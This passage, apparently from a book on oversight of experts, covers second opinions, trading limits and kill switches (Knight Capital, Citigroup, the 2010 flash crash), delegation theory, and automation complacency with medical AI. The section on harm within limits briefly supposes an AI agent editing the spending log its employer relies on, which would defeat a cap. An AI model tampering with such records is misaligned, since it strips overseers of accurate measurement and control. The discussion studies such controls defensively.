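Nurses check each other's work far more often than surgeons do. Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them. One well-known comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. A later systematic review, cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence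 that double-checking reduces errors.

When a second nurse checks a colleague's work, she often isn't giving a second opinion. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, describes checks ranging from fully independent to "primed", in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already told her. Both kinds leave the same signatures on the chart. Interruptions and staff shortages make proper checks less likely.

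Each nurse may also take less care because she relies on the other. If one nurse working alone misses 10% of errors, two equally careful nurses with independent errors would miss 1%. But if each relaxes enough to miss 30%, together they will miss 9%, and the hospital will have doubled the work to catch one more error in every hundred. Two-person crews supervising automation could relax in the same way.

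Breast screening is a more encouraging example. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) ran a randomised trial there with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used an AI system detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. They raised no more false alarms, so the catch rate rose without an increase in the false override rate. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could have been due to chance. In interim results, the AI system had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

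Radiologists still made the decisions, so the results can't be attributed to the AI system alone. But the trial suggests that a machine can usefully support a human expert even if it would add little to another machine's assessment. It also measured accuracy against cancers that doctors later confirmed, which few studies of second opinions can do.

### Can the prospect of a second opinion keep experts honest?

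The garage in the earlier example earns 2 on a cheap repair and 4 on a thorough one. When a car has only a minor fault, the garage earns 2 by honestly recommending the cheap repair. If it recommends the thorough repair instead, a share s of customers go to another garage for a second opinion and never return, so it earns 4(1 − s) on average. Overtreatment is therefore less profitable than honesty when more than half of customers would seek a second opinion.

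A second opinion takes time and money, so it is worthwhile to customers only if there is a real chance that the first garage is cheating. If every garage were honest, nobody would check, and cheating would become profitable again. Economic models therefore often predict a balance in which some experts cheat and some customers check. Colombo and Ursino (2020), in *Beliefs, credence goods and information campaigns*, add that if customers think highly enough of experts, dishonest experts can overtreat all their customers.

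*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) tested in the laboratory whether second opinions deter overtreatment. Overtreatment fell significantly when customers could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were cheaper, customers bought more of them, but overtreatment didn't fall any further. The savings from less overtreatment exceeded what customers spent on searching only when second opinions were cheap.

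The prospect of a second opinion had less effect on real dentists. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treatment. Dentists with short waiting times were more likely to do so, while the number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference. On some visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists gave free advice and was waiting for a reply. This reduced overtreatment only slightly, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

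The patient would have gained much more by actually going to another dentist. If he had picked one at random after being told he needed treatment, the second dentist would have had a 72% chance of telling him he didn't.

A public campaign in the Swiss canton of Ticino in 1984 apparently had more success. It published figures suggesting that surgeons there were removing too many wombs, and advised women to get a second opinion. Colombo and Ursino describe the effects as powerful and statistically well documented. But the campaign also made surgeons aware that the public was watching them and gave women a reason to refuse surgery, so the whole effect can't be attributed to second opinions alone.

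Some of the German doctors in the interview study thought they would reconsider their recommendations and explain them more carefully if they expected patients to ask someone else. But in experiments published in 2015, the psychologists Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that the person they were advising could get a second opinion. An adviser may feel less responsible for someone who has another source of advice. So a patient can't assume that her doctor will give better advice if she says she will get a second opinion.

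### Telling the second expert about the first

In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) sent undercover customers to 103 German computer repair shops. Each customer brought a computer that wouldn't start because both memory modules were broken. Some only asked for a repair. Others added that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, in some cases an irreparable one, and that they wanted a second opinion.

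About three quarters of the shops fixed the computer whether or not the customer mentioned another shop. But the average price of a successful repair rose from €189 to €228 when the customer mentioned one. The increase was clearest when the customer said the first shop had called the computer irreparable. Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops expected a customer visiting a second shop to accept any offer, or saw someone who repeated a wrong diagnosis as an easy target.

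In *Reveal it or Conceal it* (2020), an earlier version of the study, the researchers used these results to estimate what a customer would pay on average under three strategies:

| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Visit one shop and follow its advice | €277 |
| Visit one shop, mention an earlier opinion and follow its advice | €347 |
| Visit two shops, tell neither about the other and choose the cheaper repair | €223 |

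The third strategy saved money by avoiding bad advice to buy a new computer for €750. Choosing the cheaper of two quotes saved only about €27, less than the €38 fee for a second diagnosis. From the study's figures, a customer who visits one shop at a time and follows its advice has about a 14% chance of replacing the computer needlessly, compared with about 1.5% for one who visits two shops. The third strategy was a simulation and the fault was always the same, so the savings may not carry over to other repairs.

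A first opinion can also influence an honest expert who gives the second. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?*, gave eight hypothetical cases to 332 Israeli doctors and told some of them what another doctor had advised. Orthopaedic surgeons chose more invasive treatment when they knew the other doctor had suggested it, but neurologists' choices didn't change significantly. A second doctor may be right to give weight to a colleague's view, but the patient then gets less independent evidence than she thinks.

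### How to use a second opinion

A patient should choose someone whose errors and interests are likely to differ from the first surgeon's. That rules out the surgeon's business partner and probably anyone he recommends warmly. It helps if the second surgeon does the operation often, works at another hospital and knows that he won't be the one to perform it. A man with prostate cancer can ask a radiotherapy specialist as well as another urologist, since each may favour the treatment they provide. If the diagnosis depends on a biopsy, a pathologist should look at the slide again, because a second surgeon who reads only the first laboratory's report will inherit any mistake in it. Someone checking an AI system's answer will probably learn more from an original document or a knowledgeable person than from asking three more AI systems.

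A patient should tell the second doctor all her symptoms, test results and medicines, but hold back the first doctor's recommendation until the second has given his own. This isn't always possible, because referral letters and shared records often contain it. Then she can show him the first opinion and ask him to explain any difference. With an AI system, she can start a new conversation and ask again without mentioning the first answer.

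A patient should decide how she will use a second opinion before she hears it. Suppose two surgeons each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent. If she has the operation only when both recommend it, the risk of a needless operation falls from 10% to 1%, but the risk of missing a necessary one rises from 10% to 19%. This is a sensible rule for an irreversible operation that can wait. For a cheap, safe test for a dangerous disease, one recommendation should be enough.

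It is also wise to decide in advance how many opinions to get, because a patient who keeps asking until somebody agrees with her will usually find someone who does. If 28% of dentists would recommend a needless treatment, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the five dentists she asks will recommend it. She can stop earlier if no answer would change her decision, if further delay is riskier than a mistake, or if the next expert would only repeat what the others have said from the same evidence.

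When experts disagree, the singer can ask each of them what the other has got wrong. They may agree about the facts but differ over how much a rougher voice matters compared with a recurrence, and she can settle that herself. If they disagree about whether she is ill, a third expert may be less reliable than usual. In the example of the slides, pathologists never misread the easy ones, so any slide they disagree about must be hard. A third pathologist has only an even chance of reading it correctly. Another biopsy or a repeat scan in three months could tell her more. If neither is possible, she can choose the treatment that would be easiest to reverse if it turned out to be wrong.

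## Limits and stop devices in algorithmic trading

A firm that hands its trading to an algorithm has no time to have a person review each trade, whereas a patient can often wait a few weeks for a second surgeon to look at her scans. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. An employee who took five seconds to approve each one and worked 40 hours a week would have needed more than two and a half years to approve them all.

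Firms and regulators control trading algorithms mainly by deciding in advance what the algorithms may not do. A hard limit is a rule that software enforces without anyone judging each case, such as a ban on orders worth more than $10 million. A stop device, such as a kill switch, halts trading already under way.

### What takes the place of approval

Before an algorithm's order reaches an exchange, the firm's software checks it against a list of limits and blocks any order that breaks one. Other devices act later, on the firm's total position or on the whole market.

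| Control | What it does | Who usually sets it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on order size | Blocks an unusually large order | The trading firm | The largest order anyone there would place on purpose |
| Price collar | Blocks an order too far from the market price | The trading firm | How far prices normally move |
| Exposure cap | Blocks new orders once the total position is too big | The firm's risk managers | How much the firm can afford to lose |
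| Kill switch | Cancels orders that haven't yet traded | The trading firm | That something is wrong, and which algorithm is responsible |
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading for everyone | Exchanges and regulators | How large a price move justifies a pause |

A risk manager may not be able to read the algorithm's code or know why it buys a particular share, but they can still judge how much money the firm can lose before it is in trouble, and set a cap accordingly. The kill switch is harder to use, because someone has to notice a problem and decide that it is serious enough to stop trading.

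A limit also constrains traders only if they cannot raise it at will. Some clients trade through a broker's connection to the exchange. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), their orders must always pass through the broker's controls, and only the broker may change the settings.

### Five seconds in 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

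At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, and their computers soon began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, which the company carried out partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

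By 2:45, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

The investigators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, because buyers might have returned anyway. The recovery didn't depend on stopping the fund's algorithm, which kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising, and no one at the exchange had to work out who was selling or why.

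The older circuit breakers that covered the whole stock market didn't trigger that day. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause for any of the larger shares whose price moved 10% in five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. The Chicago exchange now also has longer pauses. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, trading in S&P 500 futures stops for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour outside American trading hours.

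### Forty-five minutes at Knight

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's losses to old code in the automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using the code in 2003 but never deleted it. The code had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the remaining code.

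In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had reused an old signal to switch on the new code. On the eighth server, that signal switched on the old code, which kept sending orders because its check for whether it had already bought or sold enough no longer worked. Knight traded 397 million shares while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

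Knight had controls that might have prevented this, but none of them was connected to the problem:

- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million. Nothing stopped the router from sending orders when the account passed it.
- Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy.
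- A price collar blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it didn't apply to orders that had arrived before the market opened, which included all 212.
- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. The market didn't open until 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

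The $2 million limit was nominal control in a very pure form, since it had no effect on any order, right or wrong.

Nobody had told the technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code then started running on those servers too.

Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

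### What an exposure cap would have saved

On average, Knight lost

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 per second. Someone who had disconnected the router ten minutes after the opening would still have been too late to save about $100 million.

An exposure cap could have acted sooner. Adding together the shares Knight owned and the shares it owed gives a total position of $6.65 billion, which grew by about $148 million a minute. The firm lost about 6.9 cents on each dollar of it. If the position grew steadily and losses were proportional to its size, a cap that blocked further orders would have had these effects:

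| Cap on total position | Time until it blocks orders | Remaining loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.14 million | $459.9 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million | $453 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million | $425 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million | $391 million |

Neither assumption is quite right. The position probably grew faster after the fault spread to the other seven servers, in which case the caps would have taken longer to act. A smaller position would also have cost less per dollar to close, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

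The cap would also have to count orders Knight had sent that hadn't yet traded. Otherwise the router could send another thousand orders while the position was just below the limit. Knight's existing position limits didn't count such orders.

What I find most useful about the table is how little the exact level matters.

Even a $1 billion cap would have prevented about 85% of the loss. A manager could have chosen that cap without knowing anything about the router, because Knight had no reason to hold $1 billion of shares that nobody could explain. A very low cap would have saved slightly more, but it might have interrupted legitimate trading on ordinary days.

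### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next.

A missing data feed made the mistake harder to spot. The trader checked the basket's value in a field that should have multiplied the number of units by their price. Without the feed, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale.

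A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode all of these with one click without scrolling down. One warning stated only that the value of the whole basket was unavailable because market data was missing. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Users of AI agents who face constant requests for approval can also fall into the habit of approving them without reading them.

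Hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, did much better:

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million. The algorithm carrying out the sale also limited the damage, because it was spreading the orders over the rest of the day.

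The hard blocks applied to each share separately and allowed anything up to $2 billion, which the FCA considered far too high to be effective. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole basket. Setting it required knowing only that the desk would never intentionally sell $4 billion of shares in one basket.

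Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a given percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight of the orders. A limit loosened for an emergency can easily stay in place afterwards, because it causes no trouble on ordinary days.

People watching the trading did little to help. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order and followed up four hours later. The trader found the mistake on a different screen, which showed that the desk's position was the opposite of what it should have been.

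The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, imposed another £33.9 million.

### What the rules require

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires American brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block duplicate orders, orders of an abnormal price or size, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

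Knight's review and certification, for example, were perfunctory. Its reviewers mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and didn't notice that it omitted any statement that the controls complied.

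The more detailed EU regulation requires price collars, caps on the value and volume of orders, and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. An algorithm must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee restarts it. This rule might have stopped Knight's router. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, which is a much stronger check than a warning the trader can dismiss.

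Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their open orders. It can't undo a completed trade, so Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them, a period in which Knight lost about $850,000 on average.

The regulation also requires compliance staff to have at least "a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work. They must stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details and, if they can't use the kill switch themselves, must always be able to reach someone who can. The firm must also give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. This is a sensible way to handle a competence gap because compliance staff don't have to become programmers, but it works only if they know enough to ask the programmers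 useful questions.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they left the firm. At some firms, compliance staff had a weak understanding of how those controls worked. At others, they had strong technical knowledge and questioned developers closely about how an algorithm would behave. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms didn't have a good understanding of how those had been developed. The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal attestations to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

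These findings suggest that limits can work even when the people overseeing them don't fully understand them. But the review relied on documents, data and interviews and didn't test the firms' systems with bad orders, and the people who reviewed Knight's controls had also been satisfied with them.

In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. It covers order controls, testing and outsourcing, and touches on the growing use of AI. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* explains that the briefing is not binding and grew out of a 2024 review that followed the 2022 Nordic flash crash set off by the Citigroup error. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading can count as algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm sets at least one feature of the order, such as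 its price or timing. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve each order.

Caps on orders and exposure work the same way for an AI system as for older software, because they depend on the trades it attempts, not on how it chose them. The requirement for a general understanding of the system is harder to meet. A firm can explain in one sentence an algorithm that sells 9% of recent volume, but even the developers of a system that learned its strategy from data may not be able to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar market. A firm using such a system has to rely more on trading limits and on testing the system under conditions like those of past crises.

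### Harm within the limits

A limit does not prevent harm that stays below it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake after its hard blocks had worked as designed. In the flash crash, the mutual fund's algorithm also followed its instructions. An algorithm with a daily loss cap of $100,000 could lose $25 million over 250 trading days without exceeding the cap, so a firm needs limits over longer periods as well.

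Limits on the size and price of each order can't prevent all harm, because a trader can manipulate a market with many small orders, each at a reasonable price. The EU regulation therefore requires separate surveillance for patterns that suggest manipulation, which produces alerts for people to investigate. At some of the firms the FCA reviewed in 2025, a few employees had to deal with a large number of these alerts.

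Limits also depend on accurate measurements. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, recalls the trader Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed and recorded it. A cap on losses can't restrain a trader who controls how his losses are recorded. A spending cap would likewise fail to restrain an AI agent that could edit the log its employer uses to calculate the agent's spending.

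### When stopping does damage

Stopping can also cause harm. During the flash crash, systems at many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares paused automatically after a sharp price move. Pausing was prudent for each firm, because its staff needed time to check whether the prices were real. But when many firms paused or withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny a share, and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their level shortly before.

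The five-second pause in the futures market apparently helped, while separate pauses by individual firms made matters worse in the stock market. The futures pause applied to everyone at once, so nobody could trade at an absurd price while others were absent. In the stock market, trading continued without the firms that had paused.

A firm can also hurt itself by stopping halfway. Citigroup's trader wanted to sell shares to offset a risk that the bank had taken on for a client. Cancelling the whole basket was clearly right, but the bank then had to find another way to cover that risk. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have other arrangements for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. Surgery has a similar problem, because stopping in the middle of an operation is rarely safest for the patient.

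### Do halts make people rush?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it comes, and so push the price towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theoretical argument for it in 1994.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it reached both again within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the scheme. After each pause, traders had good reason to sell quickly, because a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. But investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so we can't tell how far prices would have fallen without the circuit breaker.

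Statistical evidence is more mixed. In 2003, Cho, Russell and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated toward the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where a panic would matter most. A daily limit also differs from a brief halt, because traders have much less reason to rush to avoid a five-second pause than to avoid being unable to sell until the next day.

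### How much to delegate

Limits prevent an expert from doing some things, including useful ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when limits are worthwhile, comparing delegating every decision to an expert with delegating only a particular kind.

They assume that both the principal and the expert choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own lights. The principal is willing to delegate everything if, for every possible set of options, she expects the expert's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. If they share the same values, this requires what the paper calls total trust. Let X be any quantity she cares about, such as tomorrow's profit. Whenever she learns that the expert expects X to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t:

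E[X | the expert expects at least t] ≥ t

This has to hold for every X and every t. If their values may differ, the condition is even stricter. Once she learned exactly what the expert believes and wants, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. This is roughly because delegating everything includes delegating the choices on which they disagree. With enough possible decisions, in some of them the disagreement will harm her more than the expert's knowledge helps her.

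Delegating a single kind of decision demands far less. In one of the paper's examples, a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and she will be offered a ticket, at some price, that pays 1 if it rains. Her expert is badly underconfident, giving rain a 60% chance when it is certain and a 40% chance when it is impossible. If the ticket costs 0.55, she would refuse it on her own and get nothing. The expert would buy it only when it is going to rain, so by delegating she gains 0.45 half the time, or 0.225 on average. She does at least as well by delegating at any price. Yet she wouldn't want the expert to make all her decisions, because she knows its probabilities are wrong.

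The range of options open to the expert, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach, can be a reason for or against delegating. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open any of three boxes, while Bob can open those three and two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice can expect 0.67 from each decision she makes herself and 1.90 from each one she leaves to Bob, so she would benefit from paying him anything less than 1.23. But if the two extra boxes might contain disasters, Bob's greater reach would be a reason not to delegate.

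A hard limit takes some of those boxes away. Suppose an algorithm earns a profit of G on a normal day, but with probability m it does the most harmful thing its limits allow, which costs W. Using it is worthwhile if

(1 − m)G > mW, or m < G / (G + W)

If the algorithm makes $100,000 on a normal day and its worst possible loss is $100 million, it must go wrong on fewer than about one day in 1,000 to be worth running. If a cap keeps the worst loss to $1 million, the firm can tolerate a failure on one day in 12. Even if the cap also halves the normal profit, the firm can tolerate one day in 22. The cap greatly reduces how much the firm needs to trust the algorithm's code and aims, even though the firm has learned nothing new about them.

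In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal could refuse any project that the expert hadn't shown to be safe. An exposure cap automates a similar refusal. It works because software can measure a position in dollars and block the next order. Ian Paterson's patients had also set limits, in a sense, by consenting to particular operations, but nothing in the operating theatre stopped him from performing different operations.

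For AI agents, Spinellis recommends delegating tasks that are bounded, observable and reversible, with objective checks on the results. He suggests limiting agents' spending and access, and advises against handing over irreversible financial transactions. A company can easily cap an agent's spending, but capping the damage from a misleading email to a customer is much harder, because no software can reliably measure that damage before the agent sends the email.

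## Watching automation work: the evidence on complacency

Knight Capital's senior staff watched on a screen as the firm's unwanted position grew, and the desk covering for Citigroup's usual monitoring team didn't escalate 284 alerts. Hard limits don't prevent all harm, so firms, airlines and hospitals also rely on people to watch the automation. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well this works, first with simulated cockpits and control rooms and more recently with doctors who use AI.

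Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, and so missing some of them. A pilot who never looks at the engine gauges because a warning system monitors them is complacent. Automation bias means letting an automated system's advice, or the absence of a warning, override other available evidence. A pilot shows it if she sees from the gauges that the engine is fine but shuts it down anyway because the system reports a fire. Researchers call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no warning an error of omission.

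### Attention goes to the other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The share it missed stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

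People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied.

The difference matters even when the automation handles most malfunctions. If it handles 90 out of 100, a person who catches 33% of the rest misses about seven, while one who catches 82% misses fewer than two. The constant-reliability group also included people whose automation was consistently poor, so good automation can't be the only reason people stop looking.

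In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such results to how people divide their attention. Flying by hand and managing fuel need constant action, while the automated task seems to need none, so people shift their attention to the manual work. Most of the time nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't get rid of it. They think automation bias involves similar processes, since people can also look at a gauge without properly taking in the reading.

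Incident reports fit this account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported to a confidential American scheme between 1986 and 1992. The main way they lost track of the situation was by failing to monitor it, most commonly because another task distracted them. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami was so busy with a landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending until it was about to crash.

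Attention probably isn't the whole explanation. Gawron also reports an experiment with 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and manual tracking. If their attention had moved to the tracking, they should have been better at it.

### Rare failures and second watchers

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed often, but a real autopilot may work for years without a serious fault. Molloy and Parasuraman made the test more realistic in 1996 by letting the automation fail only once in a session. People who had other tasks were again much more likely to miss the failure than people who only had to watch the engine display.

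An earlier study, by Thackray and Touchstone in 1989, found no complacency. Participants watched a simulated air traffic display, with or without an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed, its users detected conflicts about as accurately as people who had never had it. The attention account would predict this result, because the participants had no other task. The aid also failed only twice per session, too few times to reveal a modest difference.

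Adding a second person didn't help in a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook problems that the automation hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members relied on the same machine, and each could also rely on the other, much like nurses who double-check each other's medicines.

Skitka and colleagues also found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. The training may have helped with only one kind of error because seeing advice reminds trained people to check it, and they get no such reminder when the system gives none.

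### The more the machine does

Automation can help a person decide or make the decision itself. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system could show all nearby traffic, highlight the most threatening aircraft, suggest climbing or turning left, or order the pilot to climb. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) uses "degree of automation" to mean how much of the work the system does. His rule is that a higher degree helps more when the automation works and hurts more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

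A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found this pattern across many experiments. People were also less aware of what was going on when the automation did more, but that effect was weak. Wickens warns that the correlation doesn't prove that reduced awareness causes the poor response.

In one experiment, people operated a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Some steered it entirely by hand, some steered along a line showing the best path, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice and six trials without a fault, everyone received wrong coordinates on the seventh, and the path led into a table. A separate warning about nearby hazards also failed.

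The autopilot had given the best speed and accuracy on the earlier trials, but people using it coped worst with the failure. The guidance line alone had also improved on manual control, and it did very little harm to performance when it was wrong. A principal who wants somebody to catch the machine's mistakes may therefore do better to choose a system that shows what is happening and leaves a person to act. The autopilot could still be the better choice if failures are rare and mild enough, since it has the advantage on every ordinary trial.

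### Doctors with faulty advice

In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

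Every radiologist saw suggestions, so we can't know from the experiment how many of those mammograms they would have misread alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs. The Swedish trial with about 106,000 women provides much stronger evidence that AI benefits breast screening. The findings are compatible, because AI advice can help on average and still mislead doctors when it is wrong.

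In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led experts to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

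Researchers measure how far people move towards advice with the formula

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. A pathologist who first says 40%, hears 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has a w of 0.5. This isn't necessarily bias. If the advice is independent and about as good as her own estimate, meeting it halfway is sensible. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, while general practitioners in one study of AI cancer-risk estimates moved 54%. The harm comes from giving wrong advice the same weight as right advice.

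*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a good system starts to fail. In the experiment, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. They all learned that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten cases, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

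The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

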